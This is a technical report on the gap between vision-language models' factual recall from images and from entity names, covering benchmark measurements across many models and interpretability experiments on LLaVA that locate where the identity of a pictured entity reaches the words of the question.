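# Why multimodal models recall facts about an entity less well from its picture than from its name

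## How a multimodal model takes in a picture and how language models store facts

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. Many VLMs can name a famous person, building or painting from a photo, and can answer factual questions about the subject when the question contains its name. They answer less accurately when given a photo instead of the name. Since 2024, several research groups have measured this gap and tried to trace it to particular layers of the network.

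Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, use the actor Robin Williams to illustrate the problem. A model correctly answers "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" and can name him from a photo, but it fails when shown the photo and asked "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?" The example is schematic rather than a transcript from one model. In their tests, accuracy was lower with photos than with names in all five VLMs, by up to 18 percentage points, even though they counted only entities that the model could name from the picture. When the question asked for a spouse, parent, sibling or child, a common wrong answer was the name of the person in the photo, so in those cases the model had evidently identified the person but not recalled the relative.

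In this report, the *entity* is the specific person, place, work, brand or species that a question is about. A *name question* contains the entity's name. The matching *picture question* asks for the same fact but replaces the name with an image and a phrase such as "the subject of this image". To answer a picture question, a model must work out which entity the image shows (*recognition*) and retrieve a stored fact about that entity (*fact lookup*). In a *linking failure*, the model recognises the entity and answers the name question correctly but gets the picture question wrong.

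### From the picture to the language model

Much of the work on linking failures uses the LLaVA family, a series of open models with a simple design. A network called a vision encoder turns the picture into a list of feature vectors. A projection layer then converts those vectors into *image tokens*, which are in the format that the language model accepts. The model also splits the question into text tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each of them into a vector. If $H_v$ stands for the image tokens and $H_t$ for the text tokens, the language model $f$ computes $f([H_v, H_t])$, where $[H_v, H_t]$ is a single sequence with the image tokens before the text tokens.

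The encoder is often CLIP or SigLIP, both of which are trained to give pictures and matching text similar vectors. Even so, *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) reports that in LLaVA-style models the image tokens start out misaligned with the vectors that the language model uses for words, and move closer to them only as they pass through its layers. A photo of Williams therefore enters the language model without anything equivalent to the tokens "Robin" and "Williams".

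Venhoff and colleagues sort VLMs by how they combine images with a language model. In an *adapter-based* model, developers attach a vision encoder to an already trained text-only language model, the *backbone*, through a small connecting module. Examples are the LLaVA models, Pixtral (from the French company Mistral) and Qwen2.5-VL (from Alibaba). A *natively multimodal* model, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick or Gemma 3, trains on images and text together from the beginning. In a *cross-attention* model, such as Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, the image vectors enter through extra blocks inside the backbone instead of joining the input sequence.

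The labels "adapter-based" and "natively multimodal" describe how a model is built but not how much multimodal training it has had, which may matter more. Qwen2.5-VL has the same basic layout as LLaVA, but its multimodal training used over 4 trillion tokens. A model's design also affects how researchers can compare recall from a picture with recall from a name. With an adapter-based model, they can give the picture to the full model and the name to the text-only language model it was built from. A natively multimodal model has no text-only version, so they have to give both to the same model. Even with LLaVA, the text-only model is only an approximate control, because multimodal training also changes the language model's weights.

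### Layers, positions and the running representation

Inside the language model every token, image or text, occupies a *position*, and each position carries a vector that the model revises layer by layer. A layer has two parts. The *attention* sublayer moves information between positions. The *MLP sublayer* (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already there:

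$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the running representation at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the attention update, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the MLP update. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a prediction of the next token.

Each token in the language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Since LLaVA places the picture before the question, the question tokens can draw on the image tokens, but not the reverse. What the model computes at the image positions is therefore the same whether the user asks for a spouse or a birthplace.

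The other property is that layers run in a fixed order, once for each token of output. A model of 7 or 8 billion parameters typically has 32 of them. If an identity first becomes clear at layer 20, layer 5 has already run and cannot use it. But if the model writes the name down, the name enters the next pass at the first layer, so the early layers can use it.

### How a text model recalls a fact

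Language models can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" using only their weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the internal vectors on which such completions depend. They ran each of 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times. In the first run, they processed the statement normally and saved every internal vector. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one saved vector, at one position and one layer, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Copying activations from one run into another is now a standard technique called *activation patching*.

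Vectors at the end of the sentence in the last layers had a large effect, as expected, because the model makes its prediction from there. More surprisingly, vectors at the last token of the name in the middle layers also had a large effect. Restoring a single vector at that token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the outputs of MLP sublayers at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP sublayers act as a memory that takes in a vector encoding the subject and outputs stored properties of the subject. Attention in higher layers would then copy the result to the end of the sentence.

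They also changed individual facts by editing the weights of one middle MLP layer. In their example, the edited model places the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard editing benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence about where facts are stored than it seems, because Peter Hase and others later changed facts by editing layers that the tracing method had not identified.

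Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked how the fact gets from the name to the answer. They worked with GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts per model that the model already completed correctly. An example is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple". On their account recall proceeds as follows:

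1. Early MLP sublayers enrich the last token of the name with many associations at once. For "Iron Man", the vector at that token came to encode "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In GPT-2, switching off ten consecutive early MLP sublayers cut the share of such related words by about 88%; switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
2. The relation ("is owned by") passes to the last position of the prompt.
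3. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to pull the one relevant attribute out of the enriched name. When the researchers blocked the last position from reading the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%.

The enrichment step appears to be necessary. When Geva and colleagues gave the upper attention sublayers an early, unenriched version of the name, extraction succeeded up to 50% less often. But they observed attention extracting the answer in only 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, so a good part of recall happens in other ways.

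Later studies of models newer than GPT-2 and GPT-J support the account in outline more than in detail. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the tracing on four newer models and found the early MLP site at the last token of the name in each, with some additional early attention in Qwen and a model derived from it. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) places recall in Qwen-based models more in attention than in the MLP sublayers. This matters because several widely used VLMs are built on Qwen. Whichever sublayer recalls the fact, a question that names the entity gives the model the name from the first layer, and the model starts building on it early, which is the point the argument about pictures rests on.

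### Two-step questions in text

Text-only models have a well-known weakness that resembles the Robin Williams case. They can often recall two facts separately but fail to combine them when they have to answer immediately. To complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, whom the prompt never mentions, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the *bridge entity* and the two steps *hops*.

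Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied such failures in six open models. They built 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata and discarded those that a model could complete with part of the prompt missing, since a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may be relying on a simple association. (This filter doesn't remove every shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, also exclude questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data.) To see what a vector encoded, Biran and colleagues copied it into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe an entity, and checked whether the description named Lennon, in this example.

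The bridge entity could be read from the vector at the end of "the performer of Imagine" in 41 to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer became readable at the end of the whole prompt only later, in the middle and upper layers. This suggests that lower layers find the bridge entity, middle layers pass it along and upper layers carry out the second lookup. The upper layers may not hold the fact needed for that lookup, and the lower layers, which may well hold it, have already run.

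If that is why models fail, the bridge entity should appear later in the failures. The averages support this only in part:

| Model | Number of layers | Mean layer where the bridge entity is first readable, correct answers | Same, failed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
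| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The delay exceeds one layer in three of the six models, and in two the order is slightly reversed. Biran and colleagues found stronger support with an intervention they named *back-patching*, in which they took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one and let the model continue from there. Between 32 and 66% of the failed prompts then produced the right answer for at least one of the many layer choices they tried. The figure therefore shows what the network could do if it processed the vector through its lower layers again, not what a practical repair would achieve.

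Later work casts doubt on lateness as the whole explanation. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, the two hops would be in the right order about half the time, so a model with no other handicap should answer at least half of its two-hop questions correctly. But the models they fine-tuned on invented facts scored no better than chance. They then trained the first set of facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second into layers 12 to 24 to force the right order, and the model still could not combine them. The failure is not general, however, since models often succeeded when one fact was invented and the other came from ordinary pretraining.

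Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, suggest why forming the bridge entity early enough may not be enough for the model to answer correctly. In small eight-layer transformers trained from scratch, the lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly even when the model failed. During training, the second fact had appeared only as a stand-alone question, which the lower layers answered and the upper layers only had to output. The upper layers had therefore never learned to look up that fact from an entity formed inside the network.

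These findings may not hold for longer chains or larger models. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirms the sequence of hops for two-hop questions in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, but finds that in chains of three or four hops the final answer often becomes readable before the intermediate entities do. Most of the models in these experiments are also small or medium-sized, and Balesni and colleagues saw signs that the handicap shrinks as models grow.

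### Why a picture question has the same form

The question "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?" has the same structure as the Lennon prompt. "The subject of this image" replaces "the performer of Imagine", and the bridge entity is Robin Williams, who is needed for the answer but not named in the question. Both Cohen and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues describe picture questions as two-hop problems for this reason. A VLM shown a photo of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it is in must identify the glacier before it can retrieve "Argentina". A text model that reads the words "Perito Moreno Glacier" can begin to enrich them in its first layers.

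The leading explanation of linking failures, the *late-recognition account*, comes from this comparison. On this account, the model identifies the entity, or passes its identity to the words of the question, too deep in the network for normal fact lookup.

A picture question differs from a two-hop text question in a way that could make it easier. In the Lennon prompt, the first hop is itself a fact lookup, which only the language model's own layers can perform. A picture has already passed through an entire vision encoder before it reaches the language model's first layer. If the encoder and projection produced a vector that the early MLP sublayers could treat like a name, a picture question would need no more of the language model's depth than a name question, despite its two steps. But the slow drift of image tokens towards word vectors suggests that in LLaVA-style models, the language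 model has to assemble the identity over its own layers. In that case, the layers that would normally enrich "Robin Williams" have already run by the time the model has identified him.

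## How the gap is measured and how large it is

The late-recognition account is meant to explain linking failures, but many wrong answers to picture questions occur simply because the model mistakes the entity for another one. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) examines VLMs that write out their reasoning before they answer, and traces most of their errors on factual questions about pictures to such mistakes. The models answered most of these questions correctly once the question named the entity.

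Simply comparing accuracy on picture questions and name questions would largely measure recognition. Suppose a model recognises half of the entities in a test from their pictures. It correctly answers 60% of the name questions, 60% of the picture questions about entities it recognises, and 10% of the other picture questions by luck. It scores 60% with names and 35% with pictures, a gap of 25 percentage points, even though it recalls facts equally well from names and pictures once it has recognised the entity.

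To avoid this, researchers first ask the model what a picture shows and count only the entities that it identifies correctly. The *recall gap* is the model's accuracy on name questions minus its accuracy on picture questions, over those entities. It can be stated in percentage points or as a relative loss, which divides it by the accuracy on name questions:

$$\text{recall gap} = A_{\text{name}} - A_{\text{picture}}, \qquad \text{relative loss} = \frac{A_{\text{name}} - A_{\text{picture}}}{A_{\text{name}}}$$

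The recall gap is a net figure, because a model sometimes answers correctly from the picture but not from the name:

$$A_{\text{name}} - A_{\text{picture}} = P(\text{right only from the name}) - P(\text{right only from the picture})$$

The first term on the right is the share of linking failures. If a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly only from the name and 5 only from the picture, its recall gap is 25 points, but its share of linking failures is 30%.

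### Names and pictures in the same model

Cohen and colleagues built PopVQA, a dataset of 15,395 entity-image pairs from Wikidata. They chose entities whose pages get many views, so that models would be more likely to recognise them. Celebrities make up 63.6% of the dataset, landmarks 18%, paintings 14.6% and brand logos 3.8%. Each entity has at least two questions, which a template generates from Wikidata records. For example, the record listing Marsha Garces as Robin Williams's spouse becomes "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" The researchers removed questions that anyone could answer by looking at the picture, such as questions about eye colour.

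For each model, they proceeded in three steps:

1. They showed the model each image with a prompt such as "Identify by name the subject in this image", and kept the entity if the model gave the correct name.
2. They asked each question about that entity twice, as a name question without a picture and as a picture question.
3. They calculated the share of correct answers for each entity and averaged these shares over all entities.

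| Model (year) | Entities recognised | Name questions | Picture questions | Recall gap (points) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% | 17.7 | 39% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP (2024) | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% | 16.3 | 43% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP (2024) | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% | 17.6 | 47% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B (2024) | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% | 12.1 | 18% |
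| Qwen2-VL (2024) | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% | 4.3 | 9% |

(Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the columns because of rounding.) Chance does not plausibly explain the gaps. Even for Qwen2-VL, which has the smallest gap, a test on the paired scores of each entity gave a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻²⁹.

Cohen and colleagues attribute LLaVA-1.6-34B's smaller gap to its greater depth, and Qwen2-VL's to a newer training method that also updates the vision encoder. The models differ in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot isolate these causes. Each model also answers questions about a different set of entities. Qwen2-VL recognises more than three times as many as LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the extra ones are probably less famous. This may be why Qwen2-VL scores well below LLaVA-1.6-34B on questions that name the entity.

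The averages hide large differences between types of entity. The table gives the recall gap for each type in percentage points, and a negative number means that the model did better with pictures.

| Type of entity | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP | LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP | LLaVA-1.6-34B | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 20.1 | 10.1 | 15.3 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| Landmarks | 22.2 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 12.2 | 1.5 |
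| Paintings | 17.1 | 16.5 | 9.6 | 2.0 | −16.8 |
| Brand logos | 16.2 | 13.6 | 23.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |

No type of entity is consistently the hardest. Qwen2-VL's gap is 4.3 points overall and 12.5 points for celebrities, but the model did better with pictures of paintings than with their names, answering 44.5% of picture questions and 27.6% of name questions. Without the paintings, its overall gap would be about 7 points. Cohen and colleagues think that seeing a painting lets the model make better guesses, which seems likely because a painting's style can hint at when and where it was made.

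For celebrities alone, the two stronger models differ much less than they do overall. The relative loss is 24% in LLaVA-1.6-34B and 23% in Qwen2-VL, compared with 37% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Better models recall more about people from photos, but the improvement is smaller than in the overall figures.

Brand logos make up 3.8% of the dataset but 37% of the entities on which LLaVA-1.5-7B's score is based. This is because the model recognised 343 logos, well over half of those in the dataset, but only 294 celebrities, or about 3%. Many logos contain the brand's name, which the model could have read instead of recognising the design. The gap for logos is still 16.2 points, so text inside a picture apparently helps the model less than the same text in the question, although the results do not separate logos with a name from logos without one.

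### Pictures compared with the text-only backbone

Venhoff and colleagues instead measured how much worse a VLM answers from pictures than its backbone answers from names. They took images from a large collection of Wikipedia pictures and used each page's title as the entity's name. GPT-4.1 then checked that it could find the entity in the image and wrote a question about the entity without naming it, such as "Who invented the entity shown in the image?" This produced a pool of 15,000 questions.

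As in PopVQA, the VLM first had to name the entity from the image, and the researchers discarded the question if the VLM failed. Otherwise the VLM received the image and the question, while the backbone received the entity's name and the same question. Both had to answer in one to five words without writing out their reasoning first, although most VLMs score higher when they may reason. The test continued until each VLM had 1,000 valid questions.

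| VLM (year) | Compared with | From the name | From the picture | Difference (points) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 23% | 18 | 44% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B (2024) | Llama-3-8B | 41% | 24% | 17 | 41% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | Llama-2-7B | 30% | 19% | 11 | 37% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023) | Llama-2-13B | 44% | 28% | 16 | 36% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B (2024) | Mistral-Large-2 | 68% | 56% | 12 | 18% |
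| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 31% | 5 | 14% |
| Pixtral-12B (2024) | Mistral-NeMo | 41% | 36% | 5 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 28% | 2 | 7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | none listed | 75% | 71% | 4 | 5% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | none listed | 77% | 73% | 4 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | none listed | 66% | 63% | 3 | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | none listed | 46% | 46% | 0 | 0% |
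| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | none listed | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | Qwen2.5-72B | 49% | 53% | −4 | 8% gain |

Eleven of the fourteen VLMs recalled facts less well from pictures than from names. The four LLaVA models lost between 36% and 44% of their backbone's score, while no natively multimodal model lost more than about 5%. Size alone does not remove the loss, since Pixtral-Large has 124 billion parameters and still loses 12 points.

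With 1,000 questions per model, the standard error of a difference between two scores is about 2 points, assuming the scores are independent. They come from the same questions, so the true error may be somewhat smaller. A difference of 2 or 3 points could therefore be noise, and one of 4 points is close to the limit of what the test can detect. The LLaVA models' losses are far larger.

Venhoff and colleagues list no backbone for the five natively multimodal models. An appendix gives settings for Gemma 3 12B both as a language model and as a VLM, which suggests that the same model answered from the name and from the picture, but they do not say so explicitly. If so, those five results are recall gaps in the same sense as the results on PopVQA. Each of the other nine results compares two models with different weights.

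Scores in different rows also come from different questions, because each VLM recognises a different set of entities. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scores 41% on the questions that remained for LLaVA-MORE and 36% on those that remained for Llama-3.2-Vision. The two scores within a row can be compared, but a higher score in another row does not by itself mean that a model knows more facts.

### Percentage points and relative losses

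LLaVA-1.5-7B appears in both sets of results, and its losses are similar in relative terms but not in percentage points. On PopVQA, its accuracy fell from 45.3% to 27.6%, a loss of 17.7 points. In the comparison with Llama-2-7B, accuracy fell from 30% to 19%, a loss of 11 points. The second set of questions was harder even with the name, so there were fewer correct answers to lose. As a share of accuracy with the name, the losses were 39% (17.7 divided by 45.3) and 36.7% (11 divided by 30).

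LLaVA-MORE gives a similar result. Its relative loss is 43 or 47% on PopVQA, depending on the vision encoder, and Venhoff and colleagues found 44%. The two groups used different images, questions and controls, so their close agreement on two models makes it unlikely that the gap in LLaVA models is an artefact of one dataset.

Relative loss is the better measure for comparing tests of different difficulty, but when accuracy with names is very low, a difference of one or two points becomes a large percentage. It is also still a net figure, so questions that a model answers correctly only when shown the picture offset some of the linking failures.

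### Keeping only facts that the model can recall

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, report a much larger loss than the other two groups. They took pictures from image classification datasets and treated each class label as an entity. The labels include landmarks such as Stonehenge, dishes such as baklava, and everyday things such as beetles and trains. Llama-3.1-8B generated questions and answers about these entities, partly from Wikipedia, and discarded questions that had several possible answers or that it could not answer itself.

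They then filtered the questions separately for each VLM. A question stayed in the test only if the model did all of the following:

1. It identified the entity in the image.
2. It answered correctly when it received the image together with the name question.
3. It failed to answer when it received the picture question with an uninformative image, such as a black square or random noise. A correct answer here would mean that the model could guess from the wording alone.

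About 790 questions remained on average for each combination of model and dataset. Ashok and colleagues then gave each model the name question with an uninformative image, and the picture question with the real image. They tested seven VLMs, namely three LLaVA models, two InstructBLIP models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. On average, the models answered 84.70% of name questions and 42.05% of picture questions correctly, a gap of 42.65 percentage points and a relative loss of 50%. (The paper also gives an average loss of 58.95%, apparently measured from a perfect score, but 100 minus 42.05 is 57.95.)

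These scores count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it. Requiring an exact match lowers the scores to 52.87% with names and 23.85% with pictures, and raises the relative loss slightly to 55%.

Ashok and colleagues also tested simple arithmetic with pictures of handwritten digits. For a picture of a 5, the name question would be "5 + 17 =" and the picture question "the digit in the image + 17 =". The models answered 98.66% of the name questions correctly but only 31.28% of the picture questions, even though they could identify each digit. The difficulty therefore extends beyond facts about famous entities to calculations that use something the model has to recognise in a picture. This result is a useful test for any explanation based on how models store facts.

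### Why this loss is larger

Part of the difference comes from the second filter, which keeps a question only if the model has already answered it with the name available. This removes most questions that the model can answer only from the picture, and those questions would reduce the gap.

PopVQA illustrates how much filtering the questions can change the measured gap. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 45.3% on name questions and 27.6% on picture questions, a gap of 17.7 points. If Cohen and colleagues had kept only the questions the model answers correctly from the name, its accuracy on name questions would be 100% by construction. Its accuracy on picture questions would be at most 61% (27.6 divided by 45.3), and lower if it had answered some questions correctly only from the picture. The gap would therefore grow to at least 39 points, even though the model's answers were the same. These figures are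 approximate because PopVQA scores are averages over entities, but they show that a gap in percentage points is hard to interpret without knowing how the questions were filtered.

The third filter widens the gap further by removing questions a model can guess without knowing what they are about. For example, one of the generated questions asks whether ice cream can be made with a blender, and the answer is yes. A model would tend to answer such questions correctly with either the name or the picture, which brings the two scores closer together. Ashok and colleagues had good reason to remove them, since they do not test knowledge of the entity, but neither of the other groups applied this filter.

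Filtering cannot explain the whole gap, however. The picture question and the name question with an uninformative image are both changed versions of a question that the model had already answered correctly. If a picture worked as well as a name, the two should score about the same, but the name question scores 84.70% and the picture question half that.

The results for GPT-4o are harder to reconcile. Ashok and colleagues report that accuracy fell by over half in every model, including GPT-4o, whereas Venhoff and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Given those two scores, GPT-4o must have answered at least 50% of Venhoff and colleagues' questions correctly from both the name and the picture. If they had kept only the questions it answered correctly from the name, it would still have answered at least 65% of them (50 divided by 77) correctly from the picture. The second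 filter alone therefore cannot explain the difference between the two results. The remaining explanations are the removal of guessable questions and differences in the material.

The choice of entities may well affect the measured gap, because many entities in the test by Ashok and colleagues are kinds of thing rather than individuals. For the entity "road", one question asks which road reaches the North Slope of Alaska. The question hardly makes sense when it comes with a photo of some other road and doesn't include the word "road". A photo of a snake also shows a particular species, so the model may answer about that species when the reference answer is about snakes in general. Both problems affect only the picture questions and would make the gap look larger. They hardly arise for landmarks, though, and the researchers found a gap there too.

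### Other things that affect the figures

All three tests depend on entities that the model can identify, which may be a small and unusual sample. LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised 925 entities, or 6% of PopVQA. These are presumably among the most familiar to the model, so the result may not hold for entities that it recognises less reliably.

The filter used by Venhoff and colleagues removed much less, partly because GPT-4.1 had already discarded images in which it could not find the entity. Pixtral-12B failed to name the entity in about 24% of cases. The researchers checked 100 of these failures by hand and found few completely wrong answers. More often, the model was imprecise (it gave Jackson County for City Point, Wisconsin) or used a different form of the name. The filter therefore discarded some entities that the model had recognised. The researchers saw no sign that it favoured any subject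 area.

A more basic limitation is that the tests check recognition in a separate run from the factual question. A model may name Robin Williams when asked only who is in a picture, yet fail to identify him when asked who that person's spouse is. A correct name in the first run therefore doesn't show that the model recognised him in the run that produced the wrong answer.

Visual clues mostly make the gap look smaller than it is. Cohen and colleagues describe a picture of an athlete in the French national team's uniform, from which a model can infer that he speaks French without knowing who he is. They tried to remove questions with such clues but acknowledge that some remain. Ashok and colleagues' test with an uninformative image misses these questions because it only detects those that a model can guess from the wording. Clues can also mislead, for instance when a fan in a team's shirt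 looks like a player. Leaving the image in place when adding the name, as *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) does, controls for clues because the model sees the same ones both times.

When a VLM is compared with its text-only backbone, forgetting can also add to the difference. A VLM that lost facts during multimodal training would score lower than its backbone even if it recalled equally well from pictures and names. The comparison is even less controlled for LLaVA-1.5, because Venhoff and colleagues list the Llama 2 chat model as its backbone, but the standard release builds on Vicuna, a different fine-tuned version of Llama 2.

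Results for LLaVA-1.5-7B give weak evidence that forgetting plays a minor role in that model. Cohen and colleagues put both kinds of question to the same VLM, so forgetting cannot contribute to the 39% relative loss they measured. If forgetting were important, the comparison with Llama 2 should show a clearly larger loss, but it shows a slightly smaller one, 37%. The evidence is weak because the two groups used different questions.

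Multimodal training can also add knowledge. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 4 points higher when given pictures than its backbone did when given names, which may mean it learned facts during multimodal training that the backbone lacks. It could still recall less from pictures than from names, but testing this would require asking the VLM itself the same questions with names.

### Measurements from 2026

*GraphSeer* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper about searching databases of linked facts, includes a small measurement of a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers switched off the model's reasoning mode and used 500 questions from each of two collections, one based on the YAGO database and the other on Wikidata. The model answered 6% of the YAGO questions and 11% of the Wikidata questions from a photo, compared with 8% and 14% when the question named the entity. The scores are low even with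 names because an answer counted only if it matched a fact that the researchers had set aside for the test. If a film has several actors, for example, the model could name one of them correctly and still be marked wrong.

Li and colleagues interpret the difference as the gap that Venhoff and colleagues described, but they did not control for whether the model recognised each entity. Qwen3.5-27B could name only 35% of the entities in the YAGO collection and 47% of those in the Wikidata collection. Its failure to recognise the rest could explain the entire difference.

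The scores from photos are higher than recognition alone would predict. If the model could answer only about entities it can name, and knew no more about these than about the others, it would score about 3% on the YAGO questions (35% of 8%) and 7% on the Wikidata questions (47% of 14%). Since it did better than that, it probably knows more about the entities it recognises, or it often guesses from what the photo shows. The samples are also small, and the difference on the YAGO questions is about 10 answers out of 500. These results do not show whether Qwen3.5-27B has a recall gap.

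The newest models in the three comparisons that hold recognition constant, such as Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3, date from early 2025, so these comparisons do not show how large the recall gap is in the frontier models of late 2026. The gap could be small, since Venhoff and colleagues found small losses in natively multimodal models. But Ashok and colleagues found that GPT-4o lost about 5% on one set of questions and more than half on another, so a small gap should not be assumed.

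## When the identity in the picture reaches the words of the question

The late-recognition account leaves open whether a VLM is slow to identify the entity or slow to pass its identity to the words of the question. To find the layers involved, Cohen and colleagues studied three LLaVA-type models with large recall gaps: LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) and the two versions of LLaVA-MORE-8B (2024), one with a CLIP vision encoder and one with SigLIP. The language model in each has 32 layers. They used only entities that the model could name from the picture in a normal run.

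### Swapping the picture partway through

The main experiment, *cross-patching*, pairs two pictures with the same request to identify the subject. Suppose one picture shows the basketball player LeBron James and the other the Spotify logo. The researchers run the model on the logo and save the vectors at all the image positions at a chosen layer. They then run it on the photo of James and, at the same layer, replace the vectors at the image positions with the saved ones. The vectors at the question's words still contain any information already transferred from the photo of James. The model then completes the run and gives a name.

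The model answers "Spotify" if the swap comes early and "LeBron James" if it comes late enough, because by then it has already extracted the information it uses from the image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the answer switched abruptly at about layer 20. Up to layer 14, the model named the new entity in every case, even when the two pictures showed different kinds of thing. In LLaVA-MORE, the answer switched at about layer 17 with SigLIP and, more gradually, at about layer 24 with CLIP. After layer 25, a swap had little effect on any of the models.

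Cohen and colleagues treat the switch as an upper bound on the depth at which a model identifies the entity. The model could identify it much earlier, because the experiment detects when the image tokens stop affecting the answer, which may be long after they first encode an identity. If a model's image tokens encoded "LeBron James" from layer 2 but the model only read them between layers 17 and 20, its answers would switch at the same layer as those of a model that needs 20 layers to recognise him. The identity could even have reached the words of the question early, if the model then gave more weight to what it later read from the swapped image tokens.

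Even the upper bound depends on the assumption that the information leaving the image positions already identifies the entity. If the last position instead collected visual features, such as a face and a team shirt, and matched them to a name in its later layers, recognition would finish after the switch.

### Two readings of the late switch

Cohen and colleagues give two possible explanations for these results. In the *parallel* explanation, information moves from the image tokens to the words of the question throughout the early and middle layers, while the model is still identifying the entity. Identification and fact lookup then overlap, and information that arrives later has more influence on the answer. In the *sequential* explanation, the model identifies the entity just after the middle of the network and only then starts to look up the fact. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a switch at layer 20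 would leave about 12 layers for the lookup.

Models often name the person in the photo instead of the relative the question asks about. This error fits the sequential reading well, since it would be expected if the name reached the end of the question with too few layers left to retrieve the relative. It also shows that the model identified the person in the same run that produced the wrong answer.

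It is weaker evidence about timing, though. Cohen and colleagues do not report how often the error occurs, or how often the models make it when the question contains the name. A model that does not find the spouse may answer with the most prominent name it has, regardless of the layer at which that name became available.

### Blocking access to the image tokens

A second experiment, on LLaVA-1.5-7B only, used *attention knockout*, which prevents chosen positions from attending to others. The researchers stopped the words of the question and answer from attending to the image tokens, and again asked the model to identify the subject.

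Blocking attention from a chosen layer to the end of the network had little effect when it covered only the last third of the layers, but made the model fail completely when it covered the second half or more. The sharp change came when the block started between layers 15 and 20, which agrees with the switch in the swap experiment.

Cohen and colleagues also blocked attention from the first layer up to some later one. Accuracy began to fall immediately, kept falling as the block grew, and collapsed after the middle layers. They note that the model could start reading the picture quite late and still identify most entities, so the early layers are partly redundant. How late it could start varied between photos. With the first 10 layers blocked, the model still named LeBron James from his photo. With 19 blocked, it described a man in a yellow shirt holding a basketball, and with 20 it no longer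 mentioned the ball, though the name came back briefly when the block reached layer 22. For a photo of Donald Trump, with only five layers blocked, the model described just a man in a suit and tie in front of a microphone, although the remaining 27 layers could still read the image tokens.

The Trump example is hard to explain if the model first reads the picture and only then identifies its subject. If the words of the question took nothing useful from the picture before the middle layers, blocking the first five layers should not have mattered. The gradual loss of accuracy also suggests that the two steps overlap somewhat.

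### Freezing the image tokens

Neither experiment shows how much of the language model's processing the image tokens need. To find out, Cohen and colleagues took the image-token vectors at a source layer and reinserted them at every following layer up to layer 20 (or 19, according to a figure caption). The model could still pass information from these vectors to the words of the question, but it could not develop the vectors any further in those layers.

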